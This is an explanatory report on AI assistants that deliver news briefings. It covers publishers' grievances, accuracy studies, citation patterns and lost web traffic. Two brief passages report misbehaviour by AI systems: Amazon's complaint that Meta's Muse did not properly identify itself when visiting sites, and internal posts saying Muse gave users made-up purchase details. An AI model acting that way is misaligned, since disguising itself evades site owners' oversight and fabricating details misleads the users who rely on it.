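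On its own site, the newspaper also decides which related stories to put beneath the hospital report, and it usually chooses more of its own work. In a chat, the user asks, "Why is it closing?" and the assistant may answer from a rival's article or a government page. This can be better for the user, who gets the best available explanation instead of whatever one newsroom has published, but the newspaper loses the second visit as well as the first.

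Corrections are harder to handle because they affect the reader as much as the publisher. If the newspaper discovers at ten o'clock that only one ward is closing, it can change the article and add a note, but the 7:30 message stays as it was. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can notify users when something changes, so an assistant could in principle send a correction, but OpenAI does not mention this use on its help page.

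The old message may be hard to find. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes trying a dot in the week of its launch and finding that everything went into one long conversation, which he could not search. A news briefing would sit among errands and work tasks, and a user who half remembered the hospital story would have to scroll back for it. A printed newspaper cannot be changed after delivery either, but its publisher can print a correction the next day for much the same readers. With a briefing, the publisher does not know who received the mistake and has to rely on the assistant to tell those users.

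## Why do critics say the assistants take value from journalism?

Press Gazette argues that Muse and Dots take value from journalism while giving publishers no visibility or control. The newspaper that reported the hospital closure may have paid a journalist to sit through months of board meetings, and an assistant can summarize the story in three sentences within seconds.

Any of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, Meta could pay for every article and still tell publishers nothing about who read the summaries. A publisher might be able to detect an assistant's visits to its site but have no way to stop them.

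### Do the assistants profit from work they did not pay for?

The claim that an assistant takes value from journalism is true if reporting makes the assistant more useful and the company behind it has not paid for that reporting. It does not hold where a licensing deal covers the use, and it would be much weaker if users hardly noticed when a briefing contained no journalism.

Shopping is the clearest example because the money is easier to trace. In the robot vacuum test described earlier, Pachal found that Muse used reviewers' research, then sent the buyer to shops that don't pay those reviewers. Review sites often depend on commissions from the shops they link to. Meta expects commissions to fund Muse, so income that once went to reviewers could go to Meta instead.

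News answers don't end in a sale. Meta presumably gains from the hospital story because the user opens Muse again tomorrow, and that is hard to put a price on. But the assistant seems to need a steady supply of new reporting. Kunova reports that most of the material cited in AI answers is less than a year old. A model that finished training in the spring can report a closure announced this week only if someone publishes the news.

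A briefing's source may not be a newspaper. Waugh (2026) reports in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini often ignore local publishers, even on council business and crime. If a briefing takes news of the closure from the hospital's own announcement, it uses nothing from the newspaper, and the critics' claim doesn't hold for that story. The newspaper may still lose a reader, but to a competing source rather than to a copy of its own work. The user may also miss context, since the hospital's announcement is unlikely to say much about the years of losses that a reporter would have found.

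Publishers may also contribute their reputations. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, Reeves (2026) uses a survey to argue that publishers play a crucial part in making AI answers believable. A newspaper's reputation can only help the assistant when the assistant names the newspaper, and Muse named none of its sources until Pachal pressed it. If Reeves is right, Meta and OpenAI would themselves benefit from showing their sources more prominently, which publishers would welcome.

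AI companies are starting to pay some publishers when their work appears in an answer. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) argues that even a fair price for each cited article would leave out the older journalism behind the answer, which deserves a fee too. A briefing might cite this morning's hospital report, but the model can explain how hospitals run out of money partly because it learned from years of coverage that the briefing doesn't cite. It is hard to say what that coverage is worth or why anyone should pay for it. A retired accountant may have learned about hospital finance from the same articles and owes nobody a fee for explaining it to a neighbour, although the accountant, unlike the AI companies, isn't selling explanations to millions of people.

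### If facts are free, what is the complaint?

Copyright protects a newspaper's wording but not the facts it reports, so once a paper reveals that a hospital is closing, anyone may repeat the news. Newspapers constantly repeat each other's stories, sometimes without much credit. A defender of the assistants can reasonably ask why the companies behind them should pay for facts that rival newsrooms use for free.

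A coalition of German news organisations objects that the law lets AI developers exploit journalism without investing in research or reporting themselves, according to CJR. This seems a better complaint than one about copying alone. A rival paper that rewrites the hospital story this week may break its own story next week, which the first paper can then rewrite. Muse doesn't attend board meetings or do other reporting that papers could use in return.

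Repeating news without gathering it doesn't settle the question, because bloggers and breakfast radio presenters do that too. But an assistant does it on a larger scale. It can write a separate version for every user in seconds, and answer follow-up questions that might otherwise have sent people to the article. If enough readers don't go on to the article, the newspaper may no longer be able to afford the reporter, and then there would be no story to repeat. Evidence on lost visits is needed to show how many readers that is.

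### What can publishers see?

A newspaper can usually tell how many people opened a story on its website, where they came from and whether any of them went on to subscribe. CJR's article, from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, argues that when people get news through AI tools, publishers cannot see who is reading or how they engage with the coverage, so they cannot act on that information. The article also considers a future in which bots stand in for audiences and make up most of a publisher's "readership".

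If a dot identifies itself when it opens the page, the publisher can see the visit, so the claim that publishers have no visibility at all is wrong about visits. If the assistant worked from a search index, there may have been no visit that morning. In either case, the publisher won't know whether the story made it into the briefing, whether the user read it or what they asked next, unless the AI company sends figures on how people used its stories. Payment doesn't guarantee those figures, since CJR notes that existing licensing deals do not always show in any detail how audiences engage.

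Publishers did without most of this information for centuries, because printed newspapers couldn't record which articles people read. But they knew how many copies they sold and could use that number to set advertising rates. A publisher whose story appears in a thousand Muse briefings has no equivalent number.

The missing information might also be better than anything publishers had before. CJR cites Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, who uses the term "intimacy dividend" to describe how some people are more open with AI than with other people. Their questions could reveal what CJR calls data voids, subjects on which people want information but little of it is reliable. If hundreds of residents asked their assistants whether the maternity ward would stay open, the local newspaper would do well to send a reporter, but at present it would have no way of knowing that they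 had asked.

However, sharing everything with the newspaper could expose users' private information. Someone who asks Muse about a maternity ward may be pregnant and may not have told anyone. A count of questions by subject and area would give the newspaper most of what it needs without revealing who asked, although in a small town even a count could identify someone.

British publishers have concentrated on the assistants' visits to their sites. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, reports that news chief executives and editors have asked the prime minister to back an AI transparency bill. A ban on bots that disguise themselves would help a newspaper recognise an assistant when it visits, but the newspaper would learn nothing from the ban alone about the person the briefing is for.

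### What can publishers control?

Press Gazette says publishers have no control over how AI tools summarise their coverage. The Tow Center's position is more cautious, with CJR saying they have "little control". A single publisher that kept an assistant away from its articles would be enough to refute Press Gazette's claim.

A newspaper may be able to withhold the hospital report from an assistant, but once the assistant has the text, the newspaper cannot decide which paragraphs the summary includes or whether it mentions the hospital's denial. Tobitt (2026), in *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'*, describes the same worry about Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. Liquid content is material that software can reshape into whatever form the user wants, so the publisher loses control over the form even if the software keeps every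 fact.

Blocking AI bots also has drawbacks, so publishers have no attractive option. One publishing executive told Digiday that the bots visited the company's site millions of times a week, but that blocking them might keep its articles out of products like ChatGPT, which then had 800 million weekly users. Another had leaned towards blocking because the bots took content without payment or attribution, but had become less sure, partly because traffic from search wasn't improving. The head of the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, went further in a dispute over Meta's terms for collecting content, accusing the company of holding publishers "over a barrel", as Brooker (2026) reports in *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*.

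Publishers are in a weak position because of how the new news business is structured. Werdmuller (2026), in *News will be intermediated by AI. What's next?*, discusses a report by Gina Chua and Adiel Kaplan that pictures this business as a cake with three layers. Most newsrooms are in the creation layer, which supplies the information and, as Werdmuller points out, has the least leverage. If one newspaper withholds its report on an interest-rate decision, the assistant can use any of a dozen others. A local paper with the only report on the hospital has more leverage, at least until someone else repeats the story.

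Publishers could gain leverage by acting together. According to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*, Sulzberger told the World News Media Congress that journalists had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in response to what he regards as mistreatment by AI firms. CJR finds hope in SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a coalition that began in the UK and has since admitted its first foreign member.

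### Is an assistant just another browser?

One reply to publishers' demand for control is that they have never had as much as they are asking for. When someone opens an article in Google's Chrome browser, Google neither pays the newspaper nor asks its permission. The reader can enlarge the text, hide the layout or have the computer read the article aloud. On this view, a dot is one more way for a person to read a page, and it needs only that person's permission.

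This argument is persuasive for some uses. Suppose a subscriber opens a long article on hospital finance and asks a dot for the main points. The subscriber chose the newspaper, paid for it and knows whose work it is, so it would be odd to call that extraction.

The comparison with a browser is much weaker for the 7:30 briefing. The user asked for five stories, and the assistant chose the newspapers. A browser shows the publisher's own page, usually with the paper's name at the top, while the assistant sends a new text that replaces the page. The assistant is closer to a press officer who summarizes the morning papers for a minister. Few people would object to the press officer, but the press office has probably bought the papers, and the summary is for one office rather than millions of homes.

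Browsers also normally identify themselves to websites. Amazon complains that Muse did not do so properly, and if Amazon is right, Meta can hardly rely on the comparison with browsers in that case. Pachal (2026), in *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents*, thinks publishers have every reason to be suspicious of Meta, but that the bigger problem is that nobody has decided what agents may do, so Meta has tried to set the terms itself.

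### Could publishers benefit?

An assistant that names and links to the local newspaper might introduce it to people who had never heard of it. For this to help the newspaper, the user has to notice the name and tap the link, and ideally return later. The executives who spoke to Digiday were weighing the chance of gaining readers against the risk of giving their work away.

Some publishers have gone further and begun to write with agents in mind. Ezra Eeman and Dmitry Shishkin spoke about this at the Digital Media Europe conference in October 2026. In Kunova's account, an agent reads every line, checks the byline and decides in milliseconds whether to use the story. Eeman pointed out that most people come to ChatGPT for help with a task. A report on the hospital might therefore be more useful to an agent, and would probably please human readers too, if it stated plainly which services will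 close, on what date, and where patients should go instead.

In Brooker's *LLM citation mastery* (2026), Axios publisher Nicholas Johnston calls Smart Brevity, his company's short, heavily structured house style, the best way to get AI tools to pick up a story. Time magazine has built a version of its website that AI bots can read but human visitors don't see. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, says the hidden site brings in revenue (Ponsford, *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*, 2026).

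Time's experience shows that a publisher can earn something from AI tools without waiting for an AI company to pay. It probably helps that advertisers know Time's name, and a weekly paper with four staff would struggle to sell them the same idea. The advice also has a drawback, because an article that an agent can easily summarise well gives the user less reason to open it. And if every newspaper follows the advice, none gains much advantage over the others.

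Two AI entrepreneurs, Lucky Gunasekara and Florent Daudens, want publishers to change how AI agents get their articles as well as how the articles are written. CJR reports their argument that publishers should adopt shared technical standards, which would let an agent request an article on the publisher's terms and let the publisher learn what people wanted. Daudens contrasts this with a "supplier mindset", in which a publisher signs one deal with OpenAI and hears nothing back about demand. The idea depends on AI companies using these standards to get articles. Wikipedia offered AI companies official paid access for years, but they copied its pages without paying until it complained in public.

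### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have answered Press Gazette's argument directly. OpenAI generally argues that it helps journalism. *How news organizations are using AI* describes how the Associated Press uses OpenAI's technology to strengthen reporting, and OpenAI's renewed support for the American Journalism Project, whose portfolio includes dozens of publications in 38 states. It also mentions support for WAN-IFRA, the publishers' association where Eeman works, which is relevant to his advice but doesn't make it wrong. All of this may be good for newsrooms, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because OpenAI could support one newspaper generously and still use another's reporting without paying that newspaper or telling it who read the result.

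Much of the argument is about facts that Meta and OpenAI could quickly supply. They know how often their assistants open news sites, and they could count how many users tap a link. Outsiders could find out some of these facts too. A newspaper could publish an exclusive story, have a hundred volunteers ask the assistants for a briefing the next morning, and count how many briefings included the story and how many of those named the paper. It could then block the assistants and repeat the test with another exclusive.

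No such test would show whether Meta owes the newspaper money. Gunasekara calls the current trade a "black market" and accuses AI companies of stealing, but people who think anyone should be free to repeat facts could accept all his figures and still disagree that this is stealing. Public opinion doesn't settle the question either. In a survey of more than 2,400 Canadian adults, 71 per cent wanted their government to stop AI companies taking and repackaging news without permission or compensation. But the survey was for News Media Canada, a publishers' group, and a question about "taking" is a leading one.

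People who agree that publishers deserve more may disagree about which publishers should get it. Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Center for Journalism & Liberty, whom CJR quotes, want the industry to argue for recognition on grounds of economic viability, legal obligation and democratic necessity. These grounds could direct money to different publishers. A legal obligation would be owed to the publishers whose work the AI companies used, which may well mean large national titles. Democratic necessity would support paying the small paper that covers the hospital board, including in weeks when no assistant uses its reporting.

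## How accurate is the news that AI assistants give, and whose reporting do they use?

No test of a Muse or Dots briefing has been published, so the best evidence on accuracy comes from tests of chatbots. In a large international test from 2025, journalists found at least one serious problem in 45 per cent of answers. Those problems included missing links as well as wrong facts, and the models tested are now old.

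### The EBU and BBC study of 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. Its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test that the EBU and the BBC led, with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries taking part. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted their blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to the news than usual.

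A team of 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Smaller slips counted as "some issues". Including those, 81 per cent of answers had a problem.

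An answer can have a sourcing error even when every fact in it is right. The journalists checked whether the cited source supported the assistant's claim. They recorded a significant sourcing error when the linked page did not contain the claim, when the answer had no link to a specific page, or when the answer credited a broadcaster with a claim nobody could trace.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Direct quotes (answers containing them) |
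|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 12% |

Overall, 20 per cent of answers were seriously inaccurate, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18 and 22 per cent. That is high, but much lower than the headline figure, which covers significant issues of any kind. Gemini raises the headline figure considerably, and without it about a third of answers had a significant issue.

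Most of Gemini's problems were with sources. More than half of its answers used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to another organisation or gave no link. The EBU suspects that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have led Gemini to supply the name without the article. Asking an assistant for a briefing with the newspaper's name beside each story is a similar request, so it is sensible to check a few of the links.

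Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

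The assistants also changed or invented quotations. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's bin workers had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer had a "Key Quotes" section that reworded a union leader's remark and included a council statement the journalists could not find anywhere.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result because they compete with AI companies for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada, whose English and French services both took part, is suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names could prevent raters from favouring one of the four, but not from judging AI harshly in general. However, the project teams checked every significant issue for evidence, and the published examples are hard to dispute. More seriously, nobody rated ordinary news articles by the same criteria, so the study does not measure how much worse the assistants were than a busy newsroom.

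The assistants were improving, though. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and on the BBC's own questions the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months. It fell even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used only free ones. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

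### What newer tests have found

The study seems not to have been repeated in 2026. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

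Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a benchmark that could eventually fill the gap. Its team asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives the first results, which cover 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes gave old information as current, as they had in 2025, and some described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A reader in Glasgow could act on a briefing item about a rule that applies only in England.

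Another test found chatbots more reliable than search engines at spotting foreign propaganda. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. NPR's own account, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and that the AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR had also taken part in the EBU study, so it had no obvious reason to favour chatbots.

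Other results from the same months are less encouraging. When Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, several models repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Chatbots can therefore answer wrongly even when an accurate article is available. In September, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). This is compatible with NPR's result, because a chatbot may reject a famous falsehood in a question and still rely on the outlet that spread it for other information.

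*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so make conspiracy theories seem more respectable. This problem may outlast factual errors, since looking up a date is easier for a model than assessing how much attention a fringe theory deserves.

These tests used different questions and criteria, so they cannot show whether the 45 per cent figure has fallen. It probably has, because the models have become much better, but any estimate of the drop would be a guess.

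### Would a Muse or Dots briefing be more accurate?

The nearest thing to a comparison is a product review, *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (Radochia, 2026). Radochia used both assistants and decided to stay with Muse for now, but he judged how useful they were and did not check their facts. According to the internal posts that Paul reviewed, Muse gave some users made-up details about purchases. That is a reason for caution, though inventing purchase details is a different mistake from misreporting a published article.

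There are good reasons to expect fewer errors than in 2025. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, which is several generations newer than GPT-4o. An agent can also open several articles and compare them before it writes, and for a scheduled briefing it can do this while the user is asleep, though Muse and Dots may not do this in practice. The EBU study did not include any Meta product, so its results don't apply directly to Muse Spark.

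Writing a briefing is also harder than answering most of the EBU's questions. The organisers had to choose their 30 questions well in advance, so they included fewer developing stories, which assistants handle worst. A morning briefing consists largely of such stories. Users may also not realise that a briefing item is out of date, because they haven't asked about anything in particular, whereas someone who asks who the pope is may already have heard that there was a conclave.

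Errors also add up over several items. If each of five stories in a briefing had a 20 per cent chance of a serious inaccuracy, the rate in the EBU study, and the errors were independent, about two briefings in three would contain at least one (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). If newer models had cut the rate to 5 per cent, more than one briefing in five would still contain one. The true figures may be lower, because a two-sentence summary has less room for error than a full answer, but a daily reader would probably still see a serious error fairly often, even with a good assistant.

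A paid plan may not improve accuracy as much as users hope. *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines*, a 2025 Tow Center test published by CJR, found that premium chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than their free versions. Those products are now old, but Dots is available only on paid plans, and users could easily take the price as a sign of accuracy.

### Which outlets appear in the answers?

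IPPR put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It switched off personalisation and collected more than 2,500 links. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, adds that Claude wrote the queries and that IPPR ran them in October and November 2025, counting only links within the text of an answer. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries.

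| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Its share of links to news outlets | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | None |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | None |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |

The Guardian's lead in ChatGPT looks even larger when measured by answers instead of links, since 58 per cent of answers cited it. ChatGPT cited the Telegraph in 4 per cent of answers, GB News in 3 per cent, the Sun about once and the Daily Mail not at all. IPPR's headline, that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC, is true but rests on 100 queries, in which about three answers cited GB News and none cited the BBC. The sample is easily large enough to show that the Guardian dominates and the BBC is absent, but too small to rank the outlets near the bottom reliably.

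The queries Claude invented may not resemble what British people ask, and IPPR warns that the sources can change overnight. The study also turned personalisation off, so it doesn't show how remembering a user affects an assistant's choice of sources. That matters for Muse and Dots, which remember their users. A Telegraph reader's assistant might learn to use the Telegraph more often, but it might not if the paper's articles are hard for it to reach.

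### Local questions, official answers

A study of local news found a different imbalance. Searchable, a company that specialises in businesses' visibility in AI answers, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and Google's chat-style search, AI Mode. Waugh reports that it asked 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, roads and sport. Searchable counts 30,000 prompts, so it presumably put each question about each place to each tool three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations.

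National newspapers appeared in ChatGPT's answers almost as often as local ones (18.8 per cent against 21.2 per cent), although every question was about a particular place. Only one local title, Wales Online, was among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources, and it ranked eighteenth, behind Wikipedia and Facebook. ChatGPT used council or government sites for 81.3 per cent of questions and local news for 0.9 per cent. The 0.9 per cent can't measure the same thing as the 21.2 per cent, and probably covers only questions about council business. For questions about crime, police websites supplied 57.8 per cent of the citations and appeared in 95.9 per cent of answers.

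Searchable has a commercial reason to tell publishers that AI tools overlook them. But the gap is very wide, and it fits IPPR's finding that journalism was the largest group of sources, with 40 per cent of citations, followed by government websites with 23 per cent.

An official source is often the right one, such as a council for its own road closures, but official sources can leave out a lot. In the EBU study, Gemini used two Kremlin pages and one Russian embassy page to answer a question about how long Vladimir Putin had been president. The answer left out the two constitutional changes that had helped him stay in power. An accuracy score would not necessarily reflect an omission like that, which is why the EBU rated context separately.

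### How blocking, licensing and search ranking shape the mix

The BBC's efforts to block AI companies are probably the main reason ChatGPT did not cite it. In response to IPPR, OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and that the company respects publishers' choices, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. But Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other source, even though the BBC had blocked it and threatened to sue. The BBC was also the most cited source in Google's AI Overviews, which publishers could not leave at the time without affecting their place in Google's search results. So blocking can greatly change the mix of sources, but how much depends on the AI company.

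The effect of licensing deals is harder to assess. The Guardian's deal with OpenAI would help to explain why the paper came first in ChatGPT, but the paper also came first in Google's Gemini, so the deal can't be the whole explanation. The Guardian is large and free to read, which must help. Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, found an earlier hint of favouritism when it asked ChatGPT about the day's news and got links to the New York Post, Reuters and Vogue. OpenAI had deals with the owners of the Post and Vogue, though it denied giving partners automatic priority. The Tow Center found in its test that a deal did not guarantee accurate citation.

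Search ranking applies to all sites that are neither blocked nor specially favoured. A council's page about its own planning decision is likely to match a question about that decision very closely, while the local paper's report may have a livelier headline and match less closely. This is an inference, since AI companies don't publish their ranking rules, but it would explain why the official sites did so well without any deal or block.

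A user can learn very little of this from a briefing. It may name the outlets it used, but a missing BBC report looks the same whether the BBC blocked the assistant, ranked too low or had no story. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* calls these "invisible editorial choices", and the think tank wants standard labels on AI news, like those on food, to explain where answers come from. Asking the assistant is unreliable too, because in the EBU test ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes said a broadcaster had no coverage of a subject when it had plenty. A user could learn more by noting the outlets named in each briefing for a week or two and comparing them with a couple of front pages.

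### Do people believe the answers?

The AOP, a publishers' trade body, commissioned Ipsos to survey 1,000 people in the UK. Reeves reports that more than 90 per cent trusted an answer when they completely trusted the news brand it cited. That fell to about 25 per cent when they felt neutral about the brand and about 10 per cent when they completely distrusted it.

The gap is large enough to take seriously, and the AOP would like AI companies to conclude from it that they need famous brands. But it is a correlation, and people who trust the BBC may be more trusting in general. If a respected name makes an answer believable, it can also do so when the linked article doesn't support the claim. The EBU study found many such citations, which one Finnish broadcaster called "ceremonial".

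A newspaper may take some of the blame for an AI assistant's errors. An Ipsos survey for the BBC, which the EBU study cites, found that 42 per cent of UK adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Just over a third of respondents, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Hardly anyone who relies on AI for news will check its answers as thoroughly as the EBU's journalists, who sometimes needed hours for a single answer.

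In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) argues from the AOP survey that people settle for convenient answers. Only about a quarter of ChatGPT users said they would click on a media link. Some stopped because the answer seemed sufficient, and others asked the chatbot a follow-up question instead. This is better evidence that users find the answers good enough than that the answers are unreliable. Someone who stops at the answer may believe it is correct, and often it will be. To show that people knowingly accept unreliable news, researchers would have to tell them how often the answers were wrong and then ask whether they would keep using the chatbot.

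In a poll by MHP, a PR agency that also analyses AI answers, 23 per cent of the British public thought AI gave a more accurate picture of political issues than the BBC (Barron, 2026, *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for*). Some of those people may have been using ChatGPT, which did not cite the BBC once in IPPR's test.

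## What do publishers lose when readers get the news from an assistant?

When a Muse user reads three sentences about the hospital closure and doesn't open the article, the newspaper loses whatever a visit to its site would have earned. That is usually a few pence, and often nothing, because many people who see a briefing would never have opened the article. Nobody seems to have published figures for Muse or Dots, so the best evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews, which cut clicks to other websites by nearly 40 per cent on the searches where they appear.

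### How a visit earns money

Advertisers pay a news site when their advertisement appears on a page, normally at a rate per thousand views. A few visitors eventually subscribe, and one subscription can be worth more than a thousand casual visits. Review sites also earn commission. Their links to shops contain a code that identifies the site, and the shop pays the site a percentage of what the reader buys.

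Most publishers rely on more than one source of income. In a survey of news executives for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), 76 per cent named subscriptions and membership as a priority for income, and 68 per cent named display advertising. Visits also have value that is harder to measure. Agarwal and Sen, two researchers writing for the economics website ProMarket, point out that publishers use visits to learn what their audience wants and to make their name known.

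A publisher's loss over a month is roughly:

net loss = (visits displaced × income per visit) − (income from referrals + licence fees)

A displaced visit is one that would have happened if the assistant had not supplied the news. Many publishers receive no licence fee.

Suppose that assistants put a local newspaper's stories in 100,000 briefings in a month, and that 30,000 of those would otherwise have led to a visit. Each visit earns an average of 4p. Advertising brings in 2p, because the visitor opens two pages that earn 1p each, and subscriptions bring in the other 2p, because one visit in 2,000 produces a subscriber worth £40. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

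| Item (illustrative) | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost from displaced visits | 30,000 × 4p | £1,200 |
| Income from people who tap a link | 1,000 × 4p | £40 |
| Licence fee | | £200 |
| Net loss for the month | £1,200 − £40 − £200 | £960 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 30,000 briefings replaced a visit. If only 5,000 had, the newspaper would have lost £200, received £240 and come out £40 ahead. It would break even at 6,000. Its reporting costs would be the same in each case. Even if Meta or OpenAI told a publisher the number of briefings, the publisher couldn't work out its loss without knowing how many replaced a visit.

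### What AI answers do to clicks

The best-known study of how AI summaries displace visits to websites is *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. Pew recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. People clicked on a search result in 15 per cent of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview only 1 per cent of the time.

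These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference. Google tends to show a summary when someone asks a question, and some questions need no click even without one. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the wording and length of each search and for differences between people, but they make no claim about cause. They also collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

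An experiment in early 2026 provides much stronger evidence. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to use a desktop Chrome extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space, which hardly anyone noticed. On searches that would normally produce an AI Overview, people without it made 0.61 clicks per search to outside websites, excluding advertisements, while people who saw it made 0.38, or 38 per cent fewer. In a later ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 per cent.

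Summaries appeared on about 42 per cent of searches, so the loss across all searches was roughly 16 per cent. Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, and those lower down made no measurable difference. That is a bad sign for publishers whose stories end up in briefings, because a briefing has no list of search results underneath it. A third group was sent to Google's chat-style AI Mode and clicked even less, but many of them dropped out, so those who stayed may not be typical.

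The experiment counted clicks to every kind of website, so its results may not hold for news. According to the Reuters Institute, Google has largely kept AI Overviews off searches about hard news. Someone who searches for the latest on a rail strike may therefore still get a list of articles, whereas an assistant that sends a morning briefing summarises hard news.

Chatbots are closer to Muse and Dots than search summaries are, but the main evidence on them is older. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 Americans who began using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard in 2022 and 2023. For about five months, they searched the web as much as before. Their searches then fell, eventually to 21.7 per cent below the earlier level. They still used search engines to find particular websites, but used them less to answer questions.

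Muse came out on 8 September, so if its users take as long to change their habits, even the earliest would not search noticeably less until late January 2027. Traffic figures from this autumn could therefore look reassuring but be a poor guide to Muse's effect. The delay may be shorter this time, though, since many Muse users already know how to use a chatbot.

### Search traffic and referrals from ChatGPT

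Chartbeat measures traffic for publishers and has data from thousands of news and media sites. Its *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. Search traffic fell 60 per cent at small publishers, those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, and 22 per cent at large ones, those with more than 100,000.

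Total page views fell only about 6 per cent from 2024 to 2025. That is compatible with a fall of a third in search traffic because search supplies a fairly small share of page views. Its share had fallen to 5.8 per cent by early February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. If search had supplied about 9 per cent of page views, losing a third of that traffic would reduce the total by only about 3 per cent. Search's share of page views probably understates how much publishers need it, since a reader who arrives from Google and then opens two more articles counts as one page view from search and two from within the site.

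ChatGPT has replaced very little of the lost traffic. Chartbeat found that referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but all AI chatbots together still supplied less than 1 per cent of page views. The Reuters Institute, also using Chartbeat's data, calculated that Google Search sends publishers 500 times as many visitors as ChatGPT. For most publishers, the referral income in the sum above is currently close to zero.

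British figures show a smaller fall but cover an earlier period. Reeves reports that referrals to premium UK publishers' websites fell by an average of 7.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. In the survey for the same project, about a quarter of ChatGPT users said they would click on a media link, and the figure was 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview. Such answers are a poor guide to how often people click. In Pew's browsing data, only one visit in a hundred led to a click on a source in the summary. The survey counted people and Pew counted visits, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still very large.

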